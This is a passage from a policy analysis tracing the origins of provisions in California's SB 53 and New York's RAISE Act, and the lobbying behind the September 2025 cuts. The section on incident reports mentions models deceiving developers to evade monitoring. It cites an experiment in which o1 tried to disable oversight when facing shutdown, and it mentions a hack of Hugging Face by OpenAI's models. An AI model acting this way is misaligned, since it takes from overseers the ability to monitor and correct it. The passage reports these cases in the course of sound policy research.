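- **Whistleblowers:** Legislators should consider protecting people who report dangers that break no law.
- **Incident reporting:** Developers should have to report harmful events and users should be able to, starting with a narrow list of harms.
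- **Scope:** Thresholds should fit a law's purpose and be easy to update. Computing power works best as a first filter, if legislators use it at all.

Some of these lessons came from the tobacco and energy industries. Oil companies, for example, had modelled global warming accurately in private while stressing the uncertainty in public.

Much of this resembled the disclosure rules in SB 1047. MultiState found the resemblance surprising because Fei-Fei Li, one of the group's three leaders, had opposed that bill. The group knew the bill and listed it with the EU AI Act and the Seoul commitments as earlier attempts to make safety practices more transparent. Wiener said the group's draft built on conversations "we began in the legislature last year". Ideas that appear in SB 1047, the report and SB 53 therefore did not begin with the Working Group, though its endorsement may explain why Newsom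 accepted them the second time.

### What SB 53 took from the report

SB 53's drafters plainly worked from the report. The bill opens with findings, which explain its purpose but create no duties, and several of them repeat the report's sentences almost word for word. In the report, Bommasani and colleagues called whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information sharing "key instruments to increase transparency". The bill's version of that sentence omits third-party evaluations, probably because the 8 July text did not require any.

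The copied findings do not show where the bill's duties came from, but two of its operative clauses also match the report closely. One concerns outside testers. According to the report, the public should know how much time and access testers had before a model's release, whether they were independent, and whether the company limited what they could disclose. The 8 July text required a developer's transparency report to cover the same points in the same order.

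The other match is in a clause that let the Attorney General redefine "large developer" from 2027. The Attorney General would have had to consider how early a company could tell that the law covered it, how hard this was to work out, and whether outsiders could verify the answer. Bommasani and colleagues had listed the same three considerations, which they called determination time, measurability and external verifiability, and two drafters are very unlikely to have arrived at that list separately.

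Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that SB 53 drew inspiration from SB 1047, the EU AI Act and the Working Group report. They were discussing how flexibly each text decides whom to cover, so the remark is not evidence of where the bill's other clauses came from. The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, but lets regulators weigh other facts, such as the number of business users. SB 53 adopted similar flexibility and kept SB 1047's higher threshold of 10^26.

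A third clause covers risks from models that a company uses internally, perhaps before release. Developers had to describe how they tested for these risks and publish their assessments on a schedule they set themselves. The bill mentions the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms", a phrase that also appears in the report's discussion of deceptive models. The committee staff and the bill's sponsors both linked the clause to the report. But Wiener had already touched on internal use in SB 1047, which would have banned developers from using dangerous models as well as from releasing them.

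Transparency reports had a precedent in the "model cards" or "system cards" containing test results that many developers already published, though committee staff complained that these varied widely in detail. Bommasani and other researchers had also proposed "foundation model transparency reports" in a 2024 paper. The duty to publish a safety protocol also predates the report, and its central idea goes back to METR's 2023 proposal.

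Of the report's five areas for transparency, SB 53 covered safety practices, security and testing before release, but not data sources or, apart from serious incidents, the effects of models after release. It also omitted legal protection for independent researchers. California had already passed a law on training data in 2024, which may explain why SB 53 left out data sources. The other omissions suggest that Wiener and the sponsors already wanted a bill about catastrophic risk and took the recommendations that suited it.

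The bill's critics quoted the report too. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce told the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that SB 53 departed from it. The coalition cited the authors' doubts about compute thresholds and their advice to focus on "marginal risk", the danger a model adds beyond that of older tools such as search engines. Because both sides cited the report for support, a citation in a letter is much weaker evidence of a clause's origin than a match in an operative clause.

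Letters can also address an outdated version of a bill. The Chamber of Progress criticized SB 53 for using a threshold of $100 million in computing costs. That threshold was in the March version, but Wiener had replaced it by the time the committee printed the letter.

### Did safety groups shape the report?

The Working Group took outside advice in two rounds. In the first, 24 reviewers gave feedback on the draft that came out on 18 March. They included Markus Anderljung of GovAI, which counts as a safety group, and Yoshua Bengio, who had supported SB 1047. Most were university academics, including Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, a prominent sceptic of catastrophic AI risk.

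In the second round, the group invited public comments on the draft and received more than 60. Academia, industry and civil society each supplied at least a quarter, so at least 15 came from civil society. That category is much broader than safety groups and includes, for example, the digital-rights organisation CDT (2025), which sent comments.

The Governor of California (2025) announced that the final report incorporated this feedback. The changes Bommasani and colleagues listed include more emphasis on companies' internal use of models and new references to safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The sponsors later told the Assembly committee that the passage on safety cases was the basis for a clause requiring developers to explain why they decided to release a model. So two clauses in SB 53 rest on material that the Working Group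 added or strengthened while safety groups had a chance to comment.

Others could also comment on the draft, but the working group had promised respondents privacy and summarised their comments without naming them. Some respondents published their own submissions. *LawAI's Comments on the Draft Report* (Arnold, Bullock and colleagues, 2025) collects submissions that staff of the Institute for Law & AI wrote in a personal capacity. One of these, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025), praised the decision to cover whistleblowers, but that section was already in the draft. Fathom (2025) welcomed the historical case studies. By contrast, AI Alliance's *Feedback on the Draft Report by Joint California Policy Working Group* asked the working group to explain why existing laws were not enough.

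A published comment can show that someone requested a change, but not that the authors made the change because of the comment. They could also have found the ideas in their own reading. On safety cases, for example, they cited a 2025 paper by researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body. The clauses on internal use and release decisions therefore count as "begun elsewhere", with the Working Group as the source. That classification would change if a safety group had proposed either idea in a dated comment and an author recalled acting on it.

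The group sided with the critics of compute thresholds. Some respondents called the thresholds useful and necessary, while others wanted the group to dismiss them more firmly. The final report was more critical of them than the draft, but Wiener kept a compute threshold in the bill.

### Incident reports and deceptive models

The 8 July text gave developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the Attorney General and let members of the public submit reports. The combination of mandatory and voluntary reporting comes from the Working Group, as both the committee staff and the sponsors noted. SB 1047 had already proposed requiring developers to report incidents within 72 hours.

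The Working Group did not suggest a deadline. Anthropic had asked for 15 days in its July 2024 letter on SB 1047, and the EU AI Act gives providers of high-risk systems up to 15 days to report most serious incidents. Either could be the source, but Anthropic's request is more likely because Anthropic made it to the same legislature about the same duty, though no public document confirms this.

Four kinds of event counted as incidents:

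- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that caused death, injury or damage to property
- a model's use of deception against its own developer to get around controls or monitoring

The last of these did not apply if the developer had designed a test to provoke the deception. In September, Senator Scott Wiener's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* called the duty to report deception a world first. Its example was a developer who finds in routine testing that a model has lied about how well its safeguards against bioweapons work. By then the duty applied only if the lie also materially increased the risk of catastrophe.

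Bommasani and colleagues had described several experiments on deception. In one, OpenAI's o1 tried to switch off a monitoring system in 5% of cases when testers made it appear that the model would be shut down. But Bommasani and colleagues did not recommend that companies report such behaviour. Safety groups are likely sources of this clause, since many of them worry about models that deceive their developers. Wiener's staff could also have got the idea from the same experiments, though, and there is no record of who proposed it.

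### Whistleblowers and the "Right to Warn"

SB 53's whistleblower protections cannot have originated with the Working Group, although Wiener's September press release presented them as one of the things the bill drew from it. They were in the bill in February, and the group did not publish its draft until March.

The March version protected employees who told the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable colleague that their company's activities posed a "critical risk", or that the company had made misleading statements about how it managed such risks. Each developer also had to set up an anonymous internal channel, update the whistleblower every month and inform its directors every quarter. As the Senate Judiciary Committee noted, Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code already protected employees who reported violations of the law. SB 53 extended similar protection to employees who reported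 dangers that might be legal.

In June 2024, current and former employees of AI companies had argued for such an extension in an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They said that ordinary whistleblower protections were too weak because they focus on illegal activity, while many AI risks were not yet regulated. They asked companies to provide an anonymous channel for concerns and to stop using contracts to silence criticism about risks.

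SB 53's sponsors made the same argument in their April 2025 letter to the Senate committee. They wrote that dangerous behaviour at an AI company might not be illegal, so the law might not protect an employee who reported it. They also objected to broad non-disclosure agreements. Tran (2025), in *Governing Frontier AI*, connects this concern with the criticism OpenAI faced in May 2024 for pressing departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements.

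The letter could plausibly have influenced SB 53 through SB 1047, since Assembly staff had opened their analysis of SB 1047 with it and both bills included an anonymous channel. The Working Group also cited the letter, but too late to have inspired the original clause. There is no statement from Wiener or a sponsor that the clause came from the letter, and a labour lawyer who had never seen the letter could have found the same gap by reading section 1102.5.

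The clause is classed as "begun elsewhere" in any case, because the signatories were individual employees and researchers and the legal model was the Labor Code. Part of the clause may also have come from companies, since the sponsors wrote that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Microsoft already had internal processes for raising concerns.

### What the Assembly committee added

The July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection is unusually helpful because staff gave reasons for most of the amendments they had agreed on with Wiener.

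They started with capability thresholds. The 8 July text required developers to describe their tests and safeguards, but not the test results that would make them act. The omission is surprising because two of the bill's sponsors were safety groups and thresholds were central to METR's original proposal. Staff found the gap by reading company statements the Working Group had quoted. Google had reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro passed an early warning threshold for cyberattacks, and OpenAI that its models were close to a "high risk" threshold for biological threats.

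The amendment required developers to publish their thresholds, explain how they would test for them and say what they would do if a model reached one. They also had to report the first time a model did. The idea had passed from METR to companies, then to the Working Group and then to the committee. It still counts as "proposed by a safety group and written by others", even if no safety group asked for it in July 2025.

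Staff compared SB 53's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents with the 72-hour deadline in New York's RAISE Act. They asked whether prompt reporting was necessary, and whether the Attorney General was the right person to deal with an emergency. Wiener kept the 15-day deadline but agreed that developers must also warn the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident posed an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The 24-hour requirement was probably the committee's own idea.

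The committee turned SB 1047's shutdown requirement into a disclosure requirement. A developer had to say whether it could promptly shut down the model copies it owned and controlled, but it did not need to have that ability. The origin of the 2024 requirement is unknown, so the verdict for this weaker version is also "undetermined".

Staff were also concerned that only the Attorney General would see the incident reports. They cited the Working Group's argument that governments and companies learn from pooled information. Wiener agreed to an annual summary of the reports, starting in 2027, that would not identify the companies or people involved.

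The audits have the most complicated history. From 2030, an independent auditor would check every year whether a developer had followed its own safety protocol, and whether the protocol was clear enough for anyone to tell. Staff pointed to three precedents:

- **SB 1047** also had compulsory audits, after a request from the Future of Life Institute.
- **The RAISE Act**, as staff described it, required them too. But their footnote links to the "A" print of the New York bill, which was not the last one, so they may have been describing an outdated text.
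- **The Working Group** wrote mainly about independent researchers testing models, which is different from checking whether a company keeps to its own rules. It also mentioned audits favourably in a few places.

The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, had her own interest in AI audits. Her bill AB 1405 would have created a register of AI auditors that year, and her AB 1018 also dealt with audits. Respondents to the Working Group's draft had called the auditing field immature, and staff argued that government should help the auditing market grow. They chose 2030 for the audits to give the market four years. The idea still fits "proposed by a safety group and written by others", because SB 1047 is the closest precedent in California. But Bauer-Kahan might well have asked for audits even if the Future of Life Institute had never mentioned them. The legislature removed the audits from SB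 53 in September.

The committee also filled in the penalties, which Wiener had left blank, and added the $100 million revenue threshold. Bommasani and colleagues had cautioned against using the usual measures of company size, because small companies can build powerful models. But they accepted that a revenue test might suit a law meant to spare startups.

### From 100 casualties to 50

The casualty threshold fell from 100 in the March and 8 July texts to 50 in the final law. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had already printed the new number for the 16 July hearing, so comparing only the July and September bills would date the change too late. The committee's summary gives 100 because it describes the bill as it then stood, but the marked-up amendments thirty pages later show 50 replacing 100.

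Staff gave no reason for halving the casualty threshold, though the change was more than technical. They explained the larger amendments one by one, then wrote that Wiener had also agreed to "various clarifying, technical, and cleanup amendments". The new figure appears without comment in the text that follows.

The business groups on record are unlikely to have asked for the lower figure, because it makes the law broader and the Chamber of Commerce coalition was already complaining that the definition was too broad. That leaves the committee, Wiener's office and the sponsors. The committee was strengthening the bill in other ways that week, which suggests that it made this change too. But its staff defended their other additions at length and said nothing about this one, which would make more sense if the change had come from Wiener or a sponsor. Neither clue is strong, and the sponsors'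 letter to the committee does not mention the number, so the verdict is "undetermined".

The change may matter less than it seems. A model that could help someone kill 50 people could often help them kill 100, and a risk of more than $1 billion in damage meets the definition regardless of casualties.

### What the sponsors say they did

In their July statements, none of the three sponsors claimed to have written any of SB 53. Nathan Calvin, by then at Encode AI, said the bill "builds off the Working Group's insights" and codifies companies' voluntary commitments. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project and Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action also credited the Working Group. Olle spent most of her statement on CalCompute, which she called a "public option for cloud computing".

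The sponsors' letter to the Assembly committee is more revealing. In it, they matched the bill's main duties to passages in the report, in one case down to the paragraph number. They added that some parts of the safety protocol mirrored the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard for AI companies that Bommasani had helped to create. The sponsors might have known the bill this well because they helped to draft it, but a careful lawyer could have learned as much by reading it for a few days.

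The sponsors may have helped draft the bill despite their modesty. Calvin had described helping to write SB 1047. In 2025 the sponsors needed Newsom's signature, so they would probably have credited his experts however much of the bill they had drafted themselves.

Wiener's working drafts or a detailed account from his staff could settle who drafted the clauses in SB 53. Until one of these becomes public, no clause can count as "drafted by a safety group". Even proof that a sponsor wrote the wording of the clause on outside testers would not change the verdict on that clause, because its substance was already in the report.

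The table gives the conclusion for each main clause as it stood after the July hearing, including some clauses that the legislature later cut or changed.

| Clause | First in SB 53 | Nearest earlier text | Who attests the link | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower protection | By March | Labor Code; SB 1047; "Right to Warn" letter | Sponsors, for the Labor Code | Begun elsewhere: labour law and AI company employees |
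| Published safety protocol | 8 July | METR's 2023 proposal; SB 1047 | Anthropic, for METR's influence on its own policy | Proposed by a safety group and written by others |
| Transparency reports | 8 July | Companies' model cards; Working Group report | Committee staff and sponsors | Begun elsewhere: companies and academics |
| Details of outside testers' access | 8 July | Working Group report | Nobody directly, but the texts match closely | Begun elsewhere: Working Group |
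| Internal-use risk assessments | 8 July | Working Group report | Committee staff and sponsors | Begun elsewhere: Working Group |
| Incident reports by developers | 8 July | SB 1047 | Nobody for the original idea | Undetermined |
| 15-day deadline | 8 July | Anthropic's 2024 letter; EU AI Act | Nobody | Begun elsewhere: probably Anthropic |
| Reports of deceptive models | 8 July | None known | Nobody | Undetermined |
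| Attorney General's power to change who is covered | 8 July | Working Group report; EU AI Act | Committee staff and sponsors | Begun elsewhere: Working Group |
| Capability thresholds | 16 July | METR's 2023 proposal; company frameworks | Committee staff, for the companies | Proposed by a safety group and written by others |
| 24-hour notice of imminent danger | 16 July | RAISE Act's 72-hour rule | Committee staff | Begun elsewhere: Assembly committee |
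| Shutdown disclosure | 16 July | SB 1047's shutdown requirement | Committee staff | Undetermined |
| Annual summaries | 16 July | Working Group report | Committee staff | Begun elsewhere: Assembly committee and Working Group |
| Audits from 2030 | 16 July | SB 1047 | Committee staff | Proposed by a safety group and written by others |
| Threshold of 50 casualties | 16 July | The bill's earlier figure of 100 | Nobody | Undetermined |

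## California's SB 53: what was cut in September 2025, and at whose request

SB 53 was at its strongest in July 2025. Before passing it in September, the legislature removed the audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and limited whistleblower protection to far fewer people at AI companies. Deleted provisions leave no wording in the law to compare with anyone's proposal, so a researcher trying to find out who asked for the cuts has to rely on dates, letters and whatever the negotiators are willing to say.

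The cuts came in two rounds. The first was on 29 August, when the Assembly Appropriations Committee ruled on hundreds of bills after deliberating in private. Two days earlier, Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmakers Hope AI Bill Can Pass Muster With Newsom* (2025) reported that Wiener was negotiating with opponents in the tech industry and trying to persuade the governor. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, published between the two rounds, reported that the audits had been cut and the revenue threshold raised from $100 million to $500 million. It still described the whistleblower rules as covering contractors, so contractors probably lost that protection in the second round, on 5 September.

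For a hearing on 11 September, staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed thirteen changes that had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". Every registered opponent was a business group, but the staff did not say which group had asked for which change. The phrase also does not show who chose the concessions, which could have been Wiener, the governor's office or even the sponsors. A deletion therefore counts as "begun elsewhere" only if some evidence ties that particular change to someone outside the safety groups. If the staff's general remark is the only evidence, the verdict is "undetermined".

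### What the trade associations wanted

The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet set out their demands in a joint letter, which the committee staff quoted at length. The groups wrote it after the 5 September amendments, so it mostly covers demands that those amendments had not met. They thanked Wiener for the improvements but still opposed the bill unless he changed it further.

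The three business groups objected to the bill's focus on large developers because a small company can also build a dangerous model, and they gave DeepSeek as an example. Raising the revenue threshold to $500 million therefore took the bill further from what they wanted, although business groups might be expected to prefer a higher threshold.

Other parts of the industry did want the change. Major companies and venture capital groups successfully lobbied to raise the threshold and remove the audits, according to an AI-generated abstract of *How California struck a landmark law to rein in rogue AI* (DiFeliciantonio 2025), Politico's October reconstruction of the negotiations. Gizmodo, also citing Politico, reported that companies with revenue below $500 million got lighter duties partly at the industry's request. Both accounts rest on Politico's reporting, so they do not confirm each other.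 But they are plausible, because OpenAI, Google and Meta would have been covered at either threshold, while investors in smaller AI companies had more to gain from the higher one.

The new threshold made the law stricter for start-ups with little revenue and a very large model. Under the July text, a developer with revenue below $100 million would have had no duties. Under the final law, any developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations must report serious incidents, obey the basic whistleblower rules and publish a short report on each model, with details such as its release date, languages and intended uses.

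The San Francisco Public Press, a non-profit news outlet, found nobody in the Capitol who would take credit for the late edits, which included removing the audits. Politico's account is the only evidence of who wanted the audits removed. A year later, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), Newsom signed a law that sets criteria for independent AI verification organisations, along with AB 1405, which requires the register of auditors to exist by 2029. OpenAI supported both laws and the Business Software Alliance opposed them. The laws regulate auditors but do not restore the audit requirement that was cut from SB 53.

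It is less clear who wanted the lower penalty. The three trade associations complained in their September letter that even $1 million was excessive for a paperwork error, but that was after the cut. They cannot have been objecting to the $10 million figure in their 12 July letter, because the penalties were still blank then. Someone may well have complained in August, but the letters quoted in the committee's analysis do not show who.

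Two other changes are easier to match with requests. In July, the Chamber of Commerce's coalition cited the Working Group's advice on marginal risk, and the September text applies that idea by excluding risks from information already public in a similar form. In comments on the July text, quoted in the Senate floor analysis, the Chamber of Progress argued that detailed public reports would expose business strategies and help malicious users. Wiener then let developers send summaries of their internal-use risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services in confidence instead of publishing them. The Chamber of Commerce's coalition still thought quarterly summaries were unnecessary and worried that hackers or foreign governments might obtain them.

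Several of the coalition's requests failed altogether. It had asked more than once for a 60-day "right to cure", which would have let a company fix a violation before facing a penalty. It also wanted more flexibility when a developer was still investigating an incident, no duty to justify redactions, and a clear statement that developers were not responsible for models that outsiders had substantially modified. It argued that AI companies did not need their own whistleblower rules, but Wiener kept those rules in a narrower form.

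### OpenAI's letter and the clause on federal rules

The trade associations' letters show only part of the lobbying. Transformer reported that companies were complaining mostly in Wiener's office this time, not in public. Wiener had written to Google, Meta, OpenAI and others in July asking for suggestions, according to Project Liberty's *The AI safety law that Big Tech supported* (2025).

One company, OpenAI, released its request in full. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked Newsom on 11 August to treat a developer as compliant with California's rules if it signed the EU code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had said the week before that it intended to sign the code, and it had already committed to working with a federal centre on testing its models, so the proposal would have left it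 little to do in California. Miles Brundage, who used to run policy research at OpenAI, suspected that the company simply wanted fewer bills. Lehane also asked the state to exempt smaller developers. He did not suggest a figure, but the request is further evidence that the higher revenue threshold came from industry.

The September text includes a provision similar to OpenAI's main request. It lets the Office of Emergency Services designate federal laws, regulations or guidance that companies can follow instead, provided they are at least as strict as SB 53 and meant to address catastrophic risk.

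| | OpenAI's request | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Signing it would count as compliance | Not recognised |
| Federal government | A safety agreement with an agency would be enough | The state can recognise laws, regulations or guidance |
| Strictness | No minimum specified | Must match or exceed SB 53 |
| Coverage | California's requirements for frontier models | Staff discussed it only in connection with incident reporting |

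After the signing, OpenAI said it was pleased California had created "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government", Tech Policy Press reported. The company evidently saw the clause as at least a partial answer to its letter. But Anthropic also preferred federal rules, and other companies were complaining about a patchwork of state laws, so OpenAI may not have been the only one to ask for it. The clause counts as "begun elsewhere", probably with OpenAI.

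### Anthropic's "technical assistance"

Wiener's communications director, Erik Mebust, told the Public Press that Anthropic had provided "technical assistance" on the bill and that Wiener had held discussions with TechNet. "Technical assistance" could mean checking a definition or proposing a whole clause, and it was just as vague when people used it to describe RAND's work on Biden's order. Anthropic had also hired a Sacramento lobbying firm, Niemela Pappas & Associates.

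Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on Monday 8 September, three days after the second round of cuts. KQED reported that it was the first large AI company to do so. The cuts may have persuaded Anthropic, or it may have decided earlier and waited for a settled text. *Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law* (2025) quotes Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark as saying the company had worked with Wiener "to help bring industry to the table", which suggests that it acted partly as a go-between.

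Anthropic's known positions fit some of the changes better than others. In 2024 it had asked Wiener to exclude contractors from SB 1047's whistleblower rules, and SB 53 now excluded them. But Anthropic itself had published the $100 million revenue threshold in July, so the increase to $500 million was probably not its idea. There is no evidence of its view on audits or stolen weights during the negotiations.

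### What Wiener's office would not say

The Public Press tried to find out who had requested each edit. On 17 September, four days after the final vote, Wiener said he could not recall many of the details. When the Public Press asked his staff for the reasons and the names of those involved, a spokesperson replied, "Unfortunately we are unable to answer these questions."

In a longer investigation that December, the San Francisco Public Press reported that it had repeatedly emailed Mebust, chief of staff Krista Pfefferkorn and legislative director Severiano Christian, but got no answer about who made the changes and why. When it requested legislative records, the Senate Rules Committee released only letters that dozens of companies and organisations had sent to other committees. The committee withheld any direct communication with Wiener or his staff under an optional exemption.

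These refusals are weak evidence of who requested the cuts, because a senator who had promised confidentiality to companies, safety groups or the governor would have refused to answer. But they do show that the missing evidence probably exists, in emails and marked-up drafts that the legislature could release.

The Public Press did find a clue about one change that wasn't on the list of cuts, the reduction of the casualty threshold from 100 to 50. In a committee hearing, Bauer-Kahan told Wiener that 100 "seems like a lot" and suggested they continue the conversation. Mebust said of the threshold, "We had to pick a number." Bauer-Kahan's remark makes her the most likely source of the change, so the verdict on that threshold tentatively changes from "undetermined" to "begun elsewhere".

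The reporting later became an issue in Wiener's campaign for Congress. He and his opponent, Connie Chan, argued about it on stage in October 2026, according to Stoll's *Our AI Reporting Reached the Congressional Candidate Debates* (2026). Stoll thought the facts got lost in the exchange.

### Why Encode accepted weaker whistleblower protection

Earlier versions of SB 53 protected employees, contractors, board members and corporate officers. The final law protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so it does not cover an engineer who works on something else and discovers a danger.

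Sunny Gandhi of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, told the Public Press that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about the harm insiders could do by revealing proprietary information. He thought some of their concerns were reasonable. If too many people qualified for whistleblower protection, he said, more of them might use it unfairly against their employers. He also said Encode took seriously the companies' wish to protect trade secrets and to avoid being "dragged in public or in private because of whistleblowers".

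Gandhi's explanation is the best evidence for any of the September cuts, because his organisation was close to the negotiations and the explanation was unlikely to please the bill's other supporters. The Signals Network, which represents whistleblowers, called the narrower scope concerning. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy said her group had wanted broad, standard protections and was disappointed. Gandhi did not name the companies, though, or say whether Encode had agreed to the change in advance or only defended it afterwards.

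The Public Press overstated how much the protection had shrunk. It reported that employees generally had to wait until someone had been hurt, with an exception for predicted catastrophes. According to the committee staff, a covered employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the new law. Neither ground requires harm to have occurred. But the danger must be catastrophic, so the law gives no special protection to someone who reports a flaw that might kill ten people.

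### Stolen weights and the governor's agencies

The July text required a developer to report any theft of a model's weights. Since 5 September, a theft has counted as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so a developer would not have to tell California that a foreign government had stolen its model until someone was hurt. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, another sponsor, told the Public Press that a thief with full control of a model could train away its safeguards. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute said a theft should be a "huge red flag" in itself. It seems unlikely that either group asked for this change, but nobody has said who did.

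Wiener also removed damage to property from the definition of a loss-of-control incident, leaving only death and injury. The July wording might have covered the 2026 hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, if a court accepted that the hack had damaged property. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI has since asked for a broader definition, to include conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information, even while a model is still in training.

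Mebust named the governor's office among the participants in the negotiations, and some of the changes look like its work. The July version of the bill required developers to send incident reports to the Attorney General, who could also redefine which developers the law covered. In the final text, the reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, and the Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature. Both agencies answer to the governor, whereas voters elect the Attorney General separately. The California Governor's Office (2025) listed both arrangements among the law's main features.

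Cost is another possible explanation. The Attorney General's Department of Justice had estimated that its new duties would cost about $2 million a year and said it could not absorb that. But Transformer still described the Attorney General as the recipient of incident reports after the Appropriations Committee had finished with the bill, so the committee probably did not make that change to save money. The governor's office could have asked for it, or Wiener could have offered it to secure a signature. Newsom said of the bargaining that "we worked with industry, but we didn't submit to industry."

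Some smaller cuts have no documented source. One bars cities and counties from making their own rules for frontier models. Another excludes harm from lawful activity of the federal government. The Public Press linked this exclusion to Defense Department partnerships with four AI companies that July, but based only on their timing. David Evan Harris, a former Meta researcher who has advised California legislators, told a US Senate hearing in 2024 that tech lobbyists often obtained last-minute changes to the state's bills. His experience is a reason to suspect that industry requested the unexplained cuts, but it does not show which company did.

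| September change | Best evidence of who asked | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Audits removed | Politico's account of the lobbying | Begun elsewhere: large companies and investors |
| Revenue threshold raised to $500 million | Politico's account; OpenAI's letter | Begun elsewhere: AI companies and investors |
| Maximum penalty cut to $1 million | No request from before the change | Undetermined |
| Whistleblower protection limited to certain employees | Encode's account; Anthropic's 2024 letter, for contractors | Begun elsewhere: AI companies |
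| Weight theft reportable only after death or injury | None | Undetermined |
| Internal-use assessments made confidential | Chamber of Progress's complaints about disclosure | Begun elsewhere: probably trade associations |
| Publicly available information exempted | The coalition's July letter | Begun elsewhere: the Working Group's idea, pressed by trade associations |
| Attorney General's power to redefine coverage removed | None, though the governor's agencies gained | Undetermined |
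| Local rules preempted | None | Undetermined |
| Lawful federal activity exempted | None | Undetermined |
| Good-faith defence added for false statements | None | Undetermined |

### What the sponsors kept

Much of the July bill survived, including CalCompute. Large developers still had to publish a framework with capability thresholds and follow it, release transparency reports, and warn the authorities within 24 hours of an imminent danger. The sponsors don't necessarily deserve credit for all of this, since a clause can survive because nobody important opposed it. The framework duty, for example, matched what the leading developers already did and what Newsom's experts had recommended, so it might have survived without the sponsors' help.

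A clause counts as "defended by a safety group" only if opposition to it is documented and there is some sign that the group's resistance made a difference. The whistleblower clause comes closest. Three trade associations argued that existing law was enough, the sponsors had argued in writing that it was not, and the final text still protects employees who report dangers that break no law. But the Working Group had also recommended this protection and the governor's office promoted it, so Wiener had other reasons to keep it.

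The sponsors lost some arguments. On 12 September, the Senate floor analysis still quoted a letter from the Secure AI Project praising the Attorney General's power to redefine large developers, a week after that power had been removed from the bill. But the sponsors did have access. Encode's Sneha Revanur said after the signing that the group was proud to have worked with both Wiener and Newsom, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. The sponsors may have used that access to save clauses that mattered more to them, perhaps by giving up audits that were still more than four years away. Such a trade would be real influence, but the final text would look the same if the companies had never objected to the clauses that survived.

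## New York's RAISE Act: the bill that passed and the text that replaced it

Ten weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, New York Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the text of her state's frontier AI bill with California's wording. She got most of what she wanted. The enacted RAISE Act keeps the name and a handful of clauses from the bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025, but nearly everything else in it comes from SB 53.

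The act has had four main texts. Assemblymember Alex Bores introduced it on 5 March 2025, and Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the Senate version on 27 March. The legislature passed an amended version on 12 June. Hochul sent back a redline on 9 December and signed the June version on 19 December, after legislators had agreed to replace it.

The replacement bill is numbered S. 8828 in the Senate and A. 9449 in the Assembly, and the New York State Assembly's *A09449 Summary* lists the two as the same bill. BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026) records that the Senate passed it on 28 January 2026, the Assembly passed it on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March as Chapter 96. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026) repeals the June text in full and puts a new article in its place from 1 January 2027. The June text was set to take effect 90 days after signing, which fell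 on 19 March. Read literally, it was in force for eight days before its replacement became law.

The redline column below relies on press reports and on SB 53 itself, because Hochul never published the document.

| | Introduced, March 2025 | Passed, June 2025 | Redline, December 2025 | Law signed in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers with over $100 million in training compute | The same | Developers with revenue over $500 million | Developers with revenue over $500 million |
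| Ban on unreasonably risky releases | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Yearly third-party audit | Yes | No | No | No |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Not reported | No |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| What triggers a report | Evidence of increased risk | Evidence of increased risk | Mostly actual harm | Mostly actual harm |
| Maximum penalty, first and later violations | 5% and 15% of compute costs | $10 million and $30 million | $1 million | $1 million and $3 million |
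| Special rule for distilled models | Yes | Yes, above $5 million | No | No |

### Who helped to draft the bill

Bores told Tech Brew in *New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety bill* (2025) that he wrote a first draft in August 2024 and sent it to all the major developers, who returned it with redlines. He circulated a second draft that December and received more redlines. He received further redlines after publishing the bill in March, and he amended it in May and June. Bores has a master's degree in computer science and worked in the tech industry for almost a decade, so he needed less technical help than most legislators would.

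Work on the New York bill began in August 2024, a month before Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The veto therefore did not prompt the bill, though it probably changed it.

Bores did not mention any safety group in his account, but that is weak evidence that none took part. When he spoke to Tech Brew, he was running for Congress and investors were lobbying against the bill, so he had good reason to stress how carefully he had listened to industry.

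Safety groups supported the bill. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), which campaigns against the power of large tech companies, named itself, Encode AI and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as supporters. In a notice for a talk by Nathan Calvin, Encode AI listed the RAISE Act as part of its "on-the-ground policy work", which could mean anything from writing clauses to organising letters. New York has no equivalent of California's formal outside sponsors, so there is no official list against which to check Encode AI's role.

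No clause of the RAISE Act can be classed as "drafted by a safety group" on this evidence. The companies could help settle the question by publishing the August or December draft, both of which Bores says they received. Either draft would show which clauses were there from the start and which came later.

### What came from SB 1047

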